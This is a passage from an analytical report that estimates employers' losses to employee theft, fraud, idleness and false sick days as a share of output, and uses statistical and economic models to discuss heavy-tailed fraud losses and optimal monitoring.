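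IBM's yearly study of data breaches, produced with Ponemon Institute, uses yet another denominator. IBM (2026) studied 602 organizations, all of which had suffered a breach. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) attributes 55 percent of the breaches to malicious attacks, 23 percent to human error and 22 percent to IT failures. The malicious attacks include those by outsiders, so the 55 percent can't be used as the share caused by malicious employees.

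The average breach cost $4.99 million, according to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), up 12 percent from the year before. Security Boulevard's *IBM Report Sees Drop in Global Data Breach Costs Except in U.S* (2025) reports that in the 2025 edition, breaches by malicious insiders were the most expensive kind, averaging $4.92 million. That is more than six times the $742,125 that Ponemon Institute gives for a malicious insider incident. The most likely reason is that IBM counts only data breaches, while Ponemon Institute counts anything that diminishes an organization's data, networks or systems.

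Estimates of how many organizations are affected also vary. PwC's *Insider Risk* (2026) reports that 33 percent of the PwC clients surveyed had an insider-related incident in 12 months. TechNadu's *Insider Risk Report Reveals Widespread Data Loss, Insider Incidents Plague Organizations* (2025) describes a survey by the security company Fortinet and Cybersecurity Insiders in which 77 percent had lost data because of an insider in 18 months. The longer period explains only part of the difference, because if a random third of organizations had an incident each year, about 45 percent would have one within 18 months. The rest presumably comes from who took part and what they counted as an incident.

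### Data theft that nobody notices

The cost figures above cover only incidents that someone discovered. This is a particular problem for data theft, because the owner still has the data afterward. A retailer can work out its total shrinkage by counting its stock, but a company can't work out even the total amount of data stolen by checking its customer list.

Employees who steal data usually do it with access they need for their jobs. Verizon says employees who take data to a new employer, or use it to start a competing business, are notoriously difficult to detect. Also, only 30 percent of businesses in the DSIT survey monitor what users do on their systems. These sources don't estimate how much theft goes unnoticed, and applying a detection rate from benefit fraud or shoplifting would be a guess.

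Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of people with access to sensitive data when they leave, and reports that this has caught many breaches. An organization could estimate how often people take data when they leave by reviewing a random sample of them. If 10 out of 200 had copied files they had no reason to take, the estimate would be 5 percent, give or take 3 percentage points. The review would miss anyone who photographed a screen, and it would count people who only wanted a copy of their own work. It also wouldn't show how much money the company lost, since a stolen client list may lead the company to lose its largest customer or may never be opened.

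## Handling losses that come mostly from a few large cases

Fraud losses vary widely. In the cases behind ACFE's 2026 report, a quarter of the losses were below $22,000, half below $104,000, and three-quarters below $600,000. But the average was $1,457,000. Only 20 percent of the cases had losses above $1 million, so at least four in five cost less than the average.

These losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large cases make up much of the total. An insurer that had to pay for every case would need the average, but that figure would be about 14 times too high for a manager who wants to know what an ordinary fraud costs.

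### How much of the money is in the largest cases

ACFE doesn't publish the individual losses, but the quartiles allow a rough reconstruction. Assume that the losses are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the spread. The quartiles of a bell curve are 1.349 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation of the logarithms is (ln 600,000 − ln 22,000) / 1.349 = (13.305 − 9.999) / 1.349 = 2.45.
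2. Find the mean, which is the median × e^(2.45²/2). That is $104,000 × 20.1, or about $2.1 million.
3. Find the share of the money in the top 5 percent of cases. The top 5 percent of a bell curve starts 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, and the share is the area of a standard bell curve below 2.45 − 1.645 = 0.805, which is 79 percent.

By the same method, the largest 20 percent of cases account for 95 percent of the money, and the largest 1 percent account for 55 percent. The smaller half of cases accounts for less than 1 percent. As a check, the curve puts 18 percent of cases above $1 million, close to the actual 20 percent.

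The curve's mean of $2.1 million isn't comparable with ACFE's $1,457,000, because ACFE limits extreme values before averaging. It gives every case in the top 2.5 percent the value of the case at the 97.5th percentile, and every case in the bottom 2.5 percent the value of the case at the 2.5th percentile. This keeps very large cases from being identified. On the fitted curve the upper limit would be about $12.7 million, so a $500 million fraud would count as that amount.

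Capping the fitted lognormal curve in the same way lowers its mean to about $1.0 million. ACFE's capped mean is about 50% higher, so the actual losses have a heavier tail than the curve, and their uncapped average must be higher than $1,457,000.

Some of that extra weight comes from falsified accounts, where the recorded loss is the amount misstated, not money anyone took. ACFE's table of losses by scheme includes 101 financial statement frauds with a mean loss of $13.9 million, or $1.4 billion in total. If ACFE capped these losses the same way as the rest, they make up about 40 percent of the $3.4 billion in recorded losses, and the other cases average about $900,000.

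The averages for some other schemes are much closer to the medians:

| Scheme | Median loss | Mean loss | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refunds and voided sales at the till | $14,000 | $38,000 | 2.7 |
| Expense claims | $35,000 | $113,000 | 3.2 |
| Payroll | $63,000 | $284,000 | 4.5 |
| False billing | $90,000 | $694,000 | 7.7 |
| Corruption | $150,000 | $1,972,000 | 13 |
| Financial statement fraud | $1,000,000 | $13,909,000 | 14 |

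A till or an expense account probably limits how much one person can take. For expense claims, a capped lognormal curve gives a mean of $115,000, almost exactly the actual mean, so the average is fairly safe to use there. The median loss also rose with the perpetrator's authority, from $50,000 for ordinary employees to $475,000 for owners and executives.

These figures probably understate how concentrated the losses are, because each examiner described only their largest case. Including the smaller frauds they left out would add many cases but little money, so the top 5 percent of cases would account for an even larger share of the losses.

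### When the average never settles down

A lognormal curve always has a finite mean, but some losses seem to follow a power law, which may not. In a power law, the chance of a loss above some large amount *x* is

P(loss > *x*) = *C* / *x*^α

where *C* is a constant and α, the tail index, determines how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1, losses above $10 million are a tenth as common as losses above $1 million.

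Suppose we sort losses into bands, such as $1 million to $10 million and $10 million to $100 million. Losses in each band are ten times as large as in the band below, but there are fewer of them. What matters for the average is which effect is stronger:

| Tail index α | Losses become rarer with each band by a factor of | Money in each band, compared with the band below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 15.8 | 0.63 times as much |
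| 1 | 10 | The same |
| 0.65 | 4.5 | 2.2 times as much |

The bands add up to a finite total when α is 1.2, but when α is 1 or less, the total grows without limit and the mean is infinite. The average of the recorded losses then tends to rise as more losses come in. At an α of 0.7, a bank with ten times as many records as another would typically find an average loss about 2.7 times as high.

Risk researchers have debated whether bank losses behave like this. Moscadelli's *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (2004) analyzed more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks, collected by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reports that Moscadelli's tail indices for eight lines of business ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, with six below 1 but only two significantly so. *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*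 (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) discusses what such heavy tails mean for how banks manage risk, including the benefit they expect from diversification. Pooling the losses of many branches normally makes the average steadier, but it doesn't when the mean is infinite.

No bank can lose an infinite amount, so *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* assumes a remote but finite upper limit, which makes it possible to calculate the average of the worst losses. Chen and Wang accept that money is finite, but warn that imposing limits can give varying or misleading results. For example, if losses follow a power law that starts at $10,000 with an α of 0.7, capping each loss at $1 billion gives a mean of about $1 million, while capping each at $100 billion gives a mean of about $4.2 million. A bank's records may contain no loss near either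 limit, so the choice between those means depends on the assumed limit.

*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) gives examples where infinite-mean models fit better, but notes that nobody can be sure such a model generated any real dataset. An employer's average loss may therefore be unreliable even with thousands of records.

Operational losses are also a poor measure of staff misconduct, because they include failed systems and outside events as well as rogue traders. *How to spot outliers* (2026) uses JPMorgan's "London Whale" trading loss of 2012 as an example of failures in calculating risk. *Semi-nonparametric Estimation of Operational Risk Capital with Extreme Loss Events* (2021) reports 423 losses from fraud by outsiders at one international bank, with a mean of 0.1 and a maximum of 30.93 in the same units. The largest loss was roughly three-quarters of the total,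 but because the mean is rounded, the share could be anywhere from half to nearly all. The heavy tail came mainly from Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Because outsiders committed these frauds, the figures don't measure how much bank employees steal, but they do show how far one case can dominate a total.

### Why some frauds grow so large

Evidence on managers' misconduct also points to a very heavy tail. *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2024) studied 1,173 corrections of company accounts that had probably been inflated on purpose. The largest 20 percent made up 92 percent of the total misstated amount, and the estimated tail index was 0.65. But a high concentration doesn't by itself show that losses follow a power law, since the lognormal curve for ACFE's cases puts 95 percent of the money in the largest 20 percent of cases.

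Cheynel and colleagues explain the large frauds with a model in which a manager doesn't know how good the company's monitoring is. The manager starts with a small fraud. If nobody notices, the manager becomes more confident that the monitoring is weak and tries a larger one. In this model, more intensive checking can even increase fraud, because a manager who isn't caught learns sooner that the monitoring is weak.

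ACFE's cases only partly fit this account. Frauds that lasted 25 to 36 months had a median loss of $250,000, compared with $100,000 for those that lasted 7 to 12 months. The loss was two and a half times as large over about three times the duration, which doesn't suggest acceleration. But frauds that lasted 49 to 60 months had a median loss of $800,000, more than three times the loss at 25 to 36 months over less than twice the duration. The groups contain different people, and those who stole fastest may also have been better placed to hide their thefts.

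### How many corporate frauds stay hidden

The largest known cases may not be the largest that happened. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the share of fraud that stays hidden, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large US public companies. After the scandal at its client Enron in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors looked at these companies more closely.

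The researchers counted frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. If both groups had committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, then

share normally detected = rate exposed at other companies / rate exposed at former Andersen clients

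For example, rates of 2 percent and 6 percent would mean that one fraud in three normally comes to light. The actual estimates ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on the definition of fraud. The researchers prefer an estimate of 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45.

Both assumptions are questionable. Andersen's clients might have been more dishonest to begin with, but they didn't look worse on eight measures of misconduct before the scandal, and the difference in exposure largely disappeared in 2004–2006. Some frauds must have survived the scrutiny, so the second assumption is almost certainly false, but that would make the true detection rate even lower than the estimate. The estimate has also changed with the data and methods. In a draft with the same title, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) put the detected share at one quarter.

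About 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud in an average year that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives 10 percent committing one, detected or not. "Fraud" here means an allegation that ended in a settlement, because hardly any of these cases reach a verdict. Dyck and colleagues then take from earlier research a cost of 25 percent of a company's share value for a detected fraud and 10.9 percent for a hidden one:

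0.10 × (0.33 × 25% + 0.67 × 10.9%) = 1.6% of share value a year

The range of 1.2 to 2.2 percent accounts for uncertainty about how common fraud is, but not about the cost per fraud. The calculation may also count some losses twice. The 25 percent fall happens once, when a fraud becomes public, but the formula counts it in full for each year of the fraud, and the detected frauds lasted nearly two years on average. Spreading the fall over the fraud's duration would lower the total to about 1.2 percent.

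Neither figure belongs in a baseline as a share of revenue, because most of the cost of a detected fraud is damage to the company's reputation, and none of it measures what employees took. The result is more useful as a warning against assuming that total losses rise in proportion to the number of frauds. If two frauds stay hidden for each one detected, there are three times as many frauds as we detect, but on these cost estimates the total loss is only about 1.9 times the detected loss.

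### Ten years without a large loss

An employer's own records can mislead even if it detects everything. Suppose a firm loses $100,000 a year to routine theft and has a 5 percent chance each year of a $10 million fraud. Its true average loss is $600,000 a year. After ten years, its records would show one of the following:

| Large frauds in ten years | Chance | Average yearly loss on record |
|---|---|---|
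| None | 59.9% | $100,000 |
| One | 31.5% | $1.1 million |
| Two or more | 8.6% | $2.1 million or more |

A firm would most likely record a figure one-sixth of the true average, and no firm would record the true average itself. Years without a large loss are also weak evidence of how likely one is. A firm with a 26 percent chance of a large loss each year would still have a 5 percent chance of going ten years without one. A short trial of AI agents is similarly weak evidence about rare, severe acts.

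Pooling ten years of records from 100 such firms would narrow the estimate of the average to $600,000, give or take about $135,000, provided that firms without a large fraud report too. But this assumes that a large fraud is known to cost $10 million. If losses have a heavy tail, the worst loss so far may be much smaller than the worst possible loss.

In *What You See and What You Don't See*, Taleb (2020) calculates how much of the true mean comes from losses larger than any in the sample. For a simple power law with an α of 1.2, this share averages about 43 percent after 100 losses and 29 percent after 1,000. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that, without assumptions about the shape of the tail, no statistical method can reliably estimate the chance of a new record loss to within a given percentage.

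### What to report

A baseline should give the number of cases, the period they cover, the median, the mean, the largest case and the share of the total that comes from the largest few percent of cases. Suppose an employer recorded 200 thefts in ten years, with a median loss of $4,000, a mean of $31,000 and a largest loss of $3.1 million, and the ten largest thefts accounted for 82 percent of the total. A reader can see that one theft accounts for half of the $6.2 million total, and that without it the mean would fall to about $15,600.

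The employer should also say how it treated extreme values. *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026), which estimates fraud against individuals for the UK government, sorts losses into bands and multiplies the number of losses in each band by its midpoint. The top band, £40,000 and above, has no midpoint, so the paper uses £60,000. A victim who lost £3 million would add only £60,000 to the total. This may be a sensible way to keep a few survey answers from dominating the estimate, but it also leaves out most of the money lost in very large cases.

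Routine and rare losses are easier to judge when they are reported on separate lines. The firm with no large fraud in ten years could report $100,000 a year in routine theft on one line and a possible $10 million fraud, with a yearly chance of up to 26 percent, on another. It could narrow that range if it can get records from similar firms.

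## Adding the losses up as a share of output

Private employers in rich countries probably lose about 3 percent of their output to theft, fraud, idling and false sick days, with a plausible range of 1 to 7 percent. Nearly two-thirds of the 3 percent is lost time. The total includes only losses that occur despite monitoring, not what employers spend on monitoring. It also omits effort that employees hold back while appearing to work, which could be larger than the whole total.

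### Converting money, goods and sick days

Output (value added) is about a third of revenue at UK businesses outside finance, so a loss of 1 percent of revenue is about 3 percent of output. Employee fraud of 0.1 to 1 percent of revenue is therefore about 0.3 to 3 percent of output. No study gives a middle value, but the geometric mean of the revenue range is about 0.3 percent, which is about 0.9 percent of output.

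Stolen stock is not listed separately because occupational fraud already includes it. Counting it twice would hardly change a national total anyway. US retail employees take perhaps $24 billion to $32 billion of goods and cash a year, or about 0.1 percent of gross domestic product, which International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts at roughly $33 trillion.

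Malicious insiders cost the largest affected organizations about 0.05 percent of revenue, or 0.15 percent of output. Some of that loss is fraud, which is already counted, so only the rest is added to the total. The total excludes losses from carelessness and stolen passwords.

For absence, the sum should count only paid sick days that employees take when they are well, and nobody has measured these directly. The low value comes from assuming that three in ten employees, roughly the share who admitted the practice to Clark and Hollinger, take one such day in a 240-day year. The middle value is half the increase in sick leave among new staff at the Italian bank once they had job protection. The high value is the whole gap in absence between protected public employees and private-sector employees in Germany, although illness must explain some of it.

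### What an idle hour costs

Employees spend an estimated 3 percent of paid hours on private activities other than meals. To turn that into a share of income, we need a value for the lost hour, and the simplest choice is what the employer paid for it. Wages and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, as International Business Times reports, so

3% × 49.6% = 1.5% of income

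If half of the 6.9 percent in Burda and colleagues' diaries were non-meal time, the loss would be about 3.5 percent of hours, or 1.7 percent of income.

Valuing an hour at its pay makes sense if employers hire until one more hour of work, with the same buildings and machines, brings in about what it costs. But an idle hour can cost less if the employee catches up later or works better after a rest. It can also cost more. When a crane operator stops, the crane stops too, and the employer loses the output of both. The table shows the loss as a percentage of income under three assumptions:

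| Paid hours lost | Hour worth half its pay | Hour worth its pay | Hour worth average output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 3% | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 6% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The exact pay share affects the middle estimate much less. Using the somewhat higher figure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* would raise it from 1.5 to 1.6 percent.

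### The combined estimate

Each cell gives a percentage of output and the assumption behind it. The percentages have a second decimal only so that readers can check the arithmetic.

| Loss | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and theft, including stock | 0.30 (0.1% of revenue) | 0.90 (0.3% of revenue) | 3.00 (1% of revenue) |
| Malicious security incidents | 0 (all counted as fraud already) | 0.08 (half counted already) | 0.15 (none counted already) |
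| Idle time, valued at pay | 0.74 (1.5% of hours) | 1.49 (3% of hours) | 2.98 (6% of hours) |
| False sick days, valued at pay | 0.06 (0.125% of hours) | 0.20 (0.41% of hours) | 0.79 (1.6% of hours) |
| **Total** | **1.1** | **2.7** | **6.9** |

The losses add up to the high total only if every component is at its worst. If the errors are unrelated, some will partly cancel others. Combining them by the usual rule, the square root of the sum of the squared deviations, narrows the range to 1.7 to 5.3 percent. That range suits an average over many employers better than a single employer, because a firm that ignores false expense claims may well ignore long lunches too.

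Fraud contributes most of the uncertainty in the total. If the ACFE examiners' estimate of 5 percent of revenue is right, and employees are responsible for all of it, then fraud alone comes to 15 percent of output and the total to about 17 percent. The case for a single-digit total therefore depends on rejecting at least one of those assumptions.

The sum mixes British and American ratios, so it doesn't describe any one country. It also measures what employers lose, which is more than a country as a whole loses, because part of what employers lose to theft goes to the employees who steal it.

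### How much more people produce when pay depends on it

None of these figures covers employees who work steadily but more slowly than they could. The best-known evidence on this comes from Safelite, a US company that installs car windshields. In 1994 and 1995, Safelite moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates averaging $20 per window, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour.

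Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, analyzed records on 3,707 installers over 19 months. Safelite introduced the plan gradually, so most installers worked under both systems. After adjusting for the month and year, Lazear found that daily output per installer rose by 0.36 on a logarithmic scale. He calls this a 36 percent gain, but the exact conversion is e^0.36 − 1, or 43 percent. The published version (Lazear, 2000) gives 44 percent, so the two versions probably differ mainly in how they convert the result.

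Part of that gain came from changes in who worked at Safelite. When Lazear compared each installer's output only with the same person's output under hourly pay, the rise was 0.20 on the logarithmic scale, or 22 percent. The remaining factor is 1.43 / 1.22 = 1.17, so the new mix of installers raised output by another 17 percent. Piece rates made the fastest installers less likely to leave, relative to slower ones. New hires also seemed better than earlier ones, once Lazear allowed for their inexperience.

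Later summaries divide the gain differently. MIT Sloan's course notes, *Safelight Autoglass*, attribute half to existing workers and half to attracting better ones. Hoffman and Stanton (2025), in *People, Practices, and Productivity*, describe the 44 percent as "largely driven by sorting", meaning who joined and left. Lazear's 1996 results don't support that description, since existing workers account for five-ninths of the gain.

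Only the 22 percent says anything about effort. It implies that an installer on hourly pay produced 82 percent as much as the same person on piece rates, a shortfall of 18 percent. If a third of all employees fell short by that much, and we value the missing work at its pay, the loss would be

18% × 1/3 × 49.6% = 3.0% of income

That is more than the middle estimate for all recorded kinds of misconduct. But the one-third is invented, and the effect of performance pay varies widely between jobs and people. Hoffman and Stanton describe an experiment in Pakistani private schools that gave some teachers performance-based raises. Pupils' results improved by 0.09 standard deviations if their teachers had preferred such raises, but by only 0.01 if their teachers had wanted fixed ones.

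### Why slower work is not clearly misconduct

Safelite's hourly installers hadn't agreed to work at a piece-rate pace. In Lazear's model, an employer paying by the hour sets a minimum output and dismisses people who consistently miss it. Everyone else has done what the employer asked. Some of the later gain may have come from learning. The gain from piece rates grew during installers' first year on the plan, and Lazear suggests they found ways to work faster or harder, but the pattern could also appear because slower installers left.

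Faster work is also more tiring, and employers have to pay for it. The same installer's pay rose by 9.6 percent under the new plan, so Safelite kept only about half of the extra output from its existing workers.

An experiment with tree planters in British Columbia shows that an employer's loss can be much smaller than the gap in effort. In *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, Shearer (2004) randomly assigned nine planters to piece rates on some days and a fixed wage on others, without telling them about the experiment. They planted about 20 percent more trees on piece rates. Each tree cost the firm 21.4 cents in pay under fixed wages and 18.6 cents under piece rates. But the fixed wage was nearly as high as piece-rate earnings, and a firm that always paid fixed wages could offer less because the job would be easier. Shearer estimates that its cost per tree would then be only 2.7 percent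 higher than under piece rates.

Piece rates can also make employees neglect work that nobody counts. Safelite could tell who had installed a broken windshield and make that person replace it without pay, but most employers can't check quality so easily. Hoffman and Stanton describe a network of car dealerships where staff would lose a bonus if they missed a target. They report that this reduced sales by 5 percent, apparently because staff concentrated on the rewarded task. They also say that paying lawyers for billable hours discourages them from mentoring colleagues. An employer that pays a salary and accepts somewhat slower work may therefore get better work overall.

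These are good reasons to keep the effort gap out of the total, but it belongs in an accompanying note, because 2.7 percent is far too low as a measure of how far employees fall short of their best possible effort.

### Gallup's $10 trillion

The polling company Gallup publishes a much larger figure each year. Its *State of the Global Workplace 2026* (2026) estimates that low employee engagement costs the world economy about $10 trillion in lost productivity, or 9 percent of GDP. Gallup's press release, *Global Employee Engagement Falls to Lowest Level Since 2020* (2026), dates that estimate to 2024. In 2025, Gallup classed only 20 percent of employees as engaged, meaning involved in and enthusiastic about their work.

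Gallup doesn't add up observed losses. It estimates how much more people would produce if everyone became engaged, using a standard formula from personnel psychology:

gain in output = *r* × *s* × *d*

Here *r* is the correlation between engagement and productivity, *s* is the standard deviation of output between workers as a percentage of the average, and *d* is the assumed rise in engagement, in standard deviations. With invented inputs of 0.3, 20 percent and 1.5, the gain would be 9 percent. Gallup applies each country's gain to its GDP per worker, multiplies by its number of workers and adds up the results.

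The $10 trillion isn't an agency cost, since a bored employee may have no interests that conflict with the employer's. Gallup says employees can become engaged when their basic needs are met and they have opportunities to learn, which depends largely on how the employer treats them. The total still includes employees who would gladly do more but whose managers never explain the job.

The formula also treats a correlation as a causal effect. Good managers may raise both engagement and output, and people may feel more enthusiastic because their team is doing well. Gallup cites many studies linking engagement to performance, but these correlations can't show how much output would rise if employers made everyone engaged.

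Gallup's 9 percent estimate uses full engagement as its comparison, which is unrealistic. Even at the organizations Gallup considers best practice, 79 percent of managers were engaged. The estimate also doesn't subtract what employers would have to spend to get every employee engaged. Adding it to the total for theft and idling would count some lost time twice, since some of the employees taking long breaks are presumably disengaged.

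### Which total to use for which organization

For a large group of private employers in a rich country, with ordinary controls and the power to dismiss people, about 3 percent of output is a defensible estimate of total losses to employees, as long as it is reported with its range of 1 to 7 percent. The same losses are about 0.9 percent of revenue, with a range of 0.4 to 2.3 percent. So the claim that companies lose "a few percent" to their staff is reasonable as a share of output but probably too high as a share of revenue.

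Losses from theft, fraud and malicious security incidents alone come to about 1 percent of output, with a range from 0.3 to 3 percent. This total excludes the time employees spend on personal matters at work, which many employers allow within limits.

An organization should redo the sum with its own accounts. If a retailer's output is 25 percent of its sales, and pay is 60 percent of that output, employee theft at 0.46 percent of sales is 1.8 percent of output. With the middle assumptions for the other losses, the total is about 4 percent of output, or 1 percent of sales. If a consulting firm's output is 75 percent of its revenue, and pay is 80 percent of that output, the middle assumptions give a total loss of about 3 percent of output, or 2.4 percent of revenue. Idle time makes up three-quarters of that loss.

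The total doesn't apply to public clinics where a third of the staff are absent on full pay. It also poorly predicts what a small firm will lose in any one year, because a few large frauds make up much of the loss.

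## Explaining why organizations tolerate the losses they do

An employer that loses 3 percent of its output to its staff could usually lose less by checking more. The standard explanation for why it doesn't is that, beyond some point, more checks cost more than they save. If that is right, the size of a tolerated loss depends largely on how well checks work and what they cost, and is weak evidence of how much harm anyone finds acceptable.

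### When one more dollar of checking saves a dollar

The theory comes from Becker (1974). *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, is about how much a society should spend on enforcing its laws. Becker rephrased this as "how many offenses should be permitted". His answer is the number that minimizes the combined cost of the offenses, of catching and convicting offenders, and of punishing them. That number is usually above zero because catching offenders costs money.

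A simple version for an employer leaves out punishment. If *m* is yearly spending on monitoring and *L*(*m*) is the loss that remains, the employer should minimize *m* + *L*(*m*). Suppose that

*L*(*m*) = $1,000,000 × e^(−*m*/100,000)

Staff would take $1 million a year without monitoring, and each $100,000 of monitoring cuts the remaining loss by 63 percent. The best level of spending follows in three steps:

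1. At any point, one more dollar of monitoring saves *L*(*m*)/100,000 dollars.
2. The saving equals one dollar when the remaining loss is $100,000, so the employer should stop there.
3. The loss falls to $100,000 when *m* = 100,000 × ln 10, or about $230,000.

The table compares this employer with two others.

| Situation | Loss without monitoring | Best spending | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
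| Original example | $1,000,000 | $230,000 | $100,000 |
| Monitoring works twice as well | $1,000,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Staff would steal twice as much | $2,000,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |

If monitoring becomes twice as effective, the employer spends less on it and tolerates half the loss, even though no one's view of acceptable harm has changed. If staff are twice as dishonest, the remaining loss stays the same because the employer spends more on monitoring. Other formulas would give different numbers, but employers will often monitor less honest staff more, which makes losses differ less than honesty does.

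The employer also has little reason to get the level of loss exactly right. In the original example, letting the loss rise to $200,000 or cutting it to $50,000 would raise the total cost by less than 10 percent. One sensible employer could therefore report four times the losses of another with identical staff.

### Making the job worth keeping

Employers can also reduce misbehavior by giving employees more to lose. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied this idea to officials who might take bribes. In the version taught by Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, an official earns *w* and could earn *v* elsewhere. With probability *p*, the government catches an official who takes a bribe, who then has to live on *v*. Writing *g* for the bribe, honesty pays if

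*p* × (*w* − *v*) ≥ (1 − *p*) × *g*

If the bribe is $1,000 and the government catches one bribe-taker in five, the job has to pay at least $4,000 more than the official could earn elsewhere to deter bribe-taking. The government can recover that cost by charging new officials an entrance fee, which they will pay because the job is worth more than others they could get. The fee works as a bond because an official who loses the job also loses the extra pay that the fee bought.

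Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, extended the argument to the whole labor market. If everyone could find an equally good job immediately, dismissal would cost employees nothing and they would all shirk. Employers therefore raise wages and hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly. Employees work properly if their wage meets the no-shirking condition:

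*w* ≥ *z* + *e* + (*e*/*q*) × (*s*/*u* + *r*)

- *z* is the unemployment benefit.
- *e* is what avoiding effort is worth to the employee.
- *q* is the yearly rate at which employers catch a shirker.
- *s* is the yearly rate at which jobs end for other reasons.
- *u* is the unemployment rate.
- *r* is the rate at which employees discount the future.

Suppose the benefit is $15,000 a year, avoiding effort is worth $5,000, and employers catch a shirker once every two years on average (*q* = 0.5). If *s* is 10 percent and *u* and *r* are both 5 percent, the wage must be at least

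$15,000 + $5,000 + $10,000 × 2.05 = $40,500

Doubling the detection rate would lower the necessary wage to $30,250, and doubling unemployment instead would lower it to $30,500. As unemployment approaches zero, the necessary wage rises without limit.

In this example, the employer pays $20,500 of the wage only because it can't watch everyone all the time. The inputs are invented and the premium is implausibly large, but a much smaller one would still matter. With pay at about half of output, a premium of 2 percent on wages would cost an employer about 1 percent of output, a third of the central estimate for all losses to employees. Surveys of theft and idling don't record such premiums.

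People without jobs bear part of the cost in this model. They would work for less, but employers can't trust them not to shirk at a lower wage. Each employer also ignores how its choices affect the wages and monitoring that other employers need. Shapiro and Stiglitz show that, in one version of the model, employers as a group monitor too much.

### Why employers check so much

Becker's reasoning also implies, oddly, that the cheapest deterrent may be a huge fine that hardly anyone has to pay, because catching people is expensive and fining them costs almost nothing. This works if offenders dislike risk or are indifferent to it, but it can fail if they enjoy it.

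*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) shows how a deposit from employees could replace monitoring. Suppose an employee can gain $1,000 by shirking, and ordinary management would catch 1 percent of shirkers without special monitoring. If every employee deposits $100,000 and forfeits it when caught, the expected penalty for shirking is $1,000, which equals the gain, so shirking isn't worth it. The employer gets honest work at the normal wage and spends nothing on monitoring.

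Real employers monitor much more than the theory predicts. Dickens and colleagues count about 7 percent of US private-sector workers outside farming as supervisors or inspectors in 1983, though supervisors also organize work. In 1985, 168 large retailers spent an average of 0.42 percent of sales on security and loss prevention. Companies look at every expense claim, at least briefly, instead of checking a few and punishing cheats severely. *Why Do Firms Monitor Workers?* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1990) also calls the theory "wildly inaccurate" as an account of how governments enforce laws.

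Employers may not ask for large deposits because employees can't afford them, but that doesn't explain why they rarely ask for small ones. Shapiro and Stiglitz see a more basic problem in that an employer could falsely accuse employees of shirking and keep their deposits. Sending forfeited deposits to charity wouldn't solve this, because the employer could still threaten to take an employee's deposit unless the employee accepted lower pay. Dickens and colleagues agree that this problem limits deposits but doubt that it is the main obstacle. If it were, large firms with good reputations should be able to collect bigger deposits and pay lower wages than small firms, but large firms pay higher wages.

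They find two other explanations more convincing. American and English courts generally refuse to enforce contractual penalties much larger than the harm done, so an employer probably couldn't keep $100,000 over $1,000 of shirking. However, such employment disputes rarely reach court, so the law may not be what stops most employers from trying.

Dickens and colleagues suspect that fairness matters most. Managers are reluctant to impose punishments they consider excessive, and harsh rules can offend honest employees, whose goodwill is valuable. The paper offers little direct measurement of this, but later field evidence on resentment of internet monitoring, and on Indian officials who excused absent staff, is consistent with their view.

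Part of the loss that employers tolerate may come from moral limits on how they treat people. Employers could deter more theft with ruinous penalties, but they choose milder ones, which require more monitoring. Because employees differ in how tempted they are, and employers can't easily tell them apart, deterring the last few thieves may cost more than it saves.

Frequent-flyer miles were an example of a tolerated loss in the 1980s. Companies paid for the flights, but employees kept the miles and sometimes chose worse flights to earn them. Experts thought companies could save up to $3 billion a year by claiming the miles. One oil company had three clerks working full-time to claim them, but most large companies seem to have given up because the effort cost more than it was worth.

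### Checks that get in the way of business

Monitoring can also drive away customers. McKenzie makes this argument in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* about outsiders who buy things with stolen card details. An online shop could stop most of them by requiring each new customer to come in person, but it would lose most of its honest customers too. Even adding a box to the checkout form tends to reduce sales.

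How much fraud a shop should accept depends on its profit margin. Suppose looser checks bring in extra orders at $100 each, some of them fraudulent. If the goods cost $10 to supply, the shop earns $90 on each honest order and loses $10 on each fraudulent one, so the extra orders are profitable as long as fewer than 90 percent are fraudulent. If the goods cost $90, the limit is 10 percent. This calculation ignores fees and penalties for disputed payments, but it fits McKenzie's observation that sellers of video games and streaming services tolerate more fraud than sellers of game consoles.

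Checks on employees have a similar hidden cost. If two people whose time costs $60 an hour each spend ten minutes approving a $20 purchase, the approval costs as much as the item. An employer choosing *m* should include that time, although it won't appear in the security budget.

McKenzie's argument shows that the best amount of fraud is above zero, but not that the present amount is the best one. *Picking Uncle Sam's pockets, with Jetson Leder-Luis*, a Complex Systems podcast episode about healthcare fraud against the US government, makes the same distinction. Its introduction suggests that fairly routine work could perhaps prevent tens of billions of dollars in fraud. If so, these losses continue even though preventing them would cost less than tolerating them.

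### Whether organizations have done the calculation

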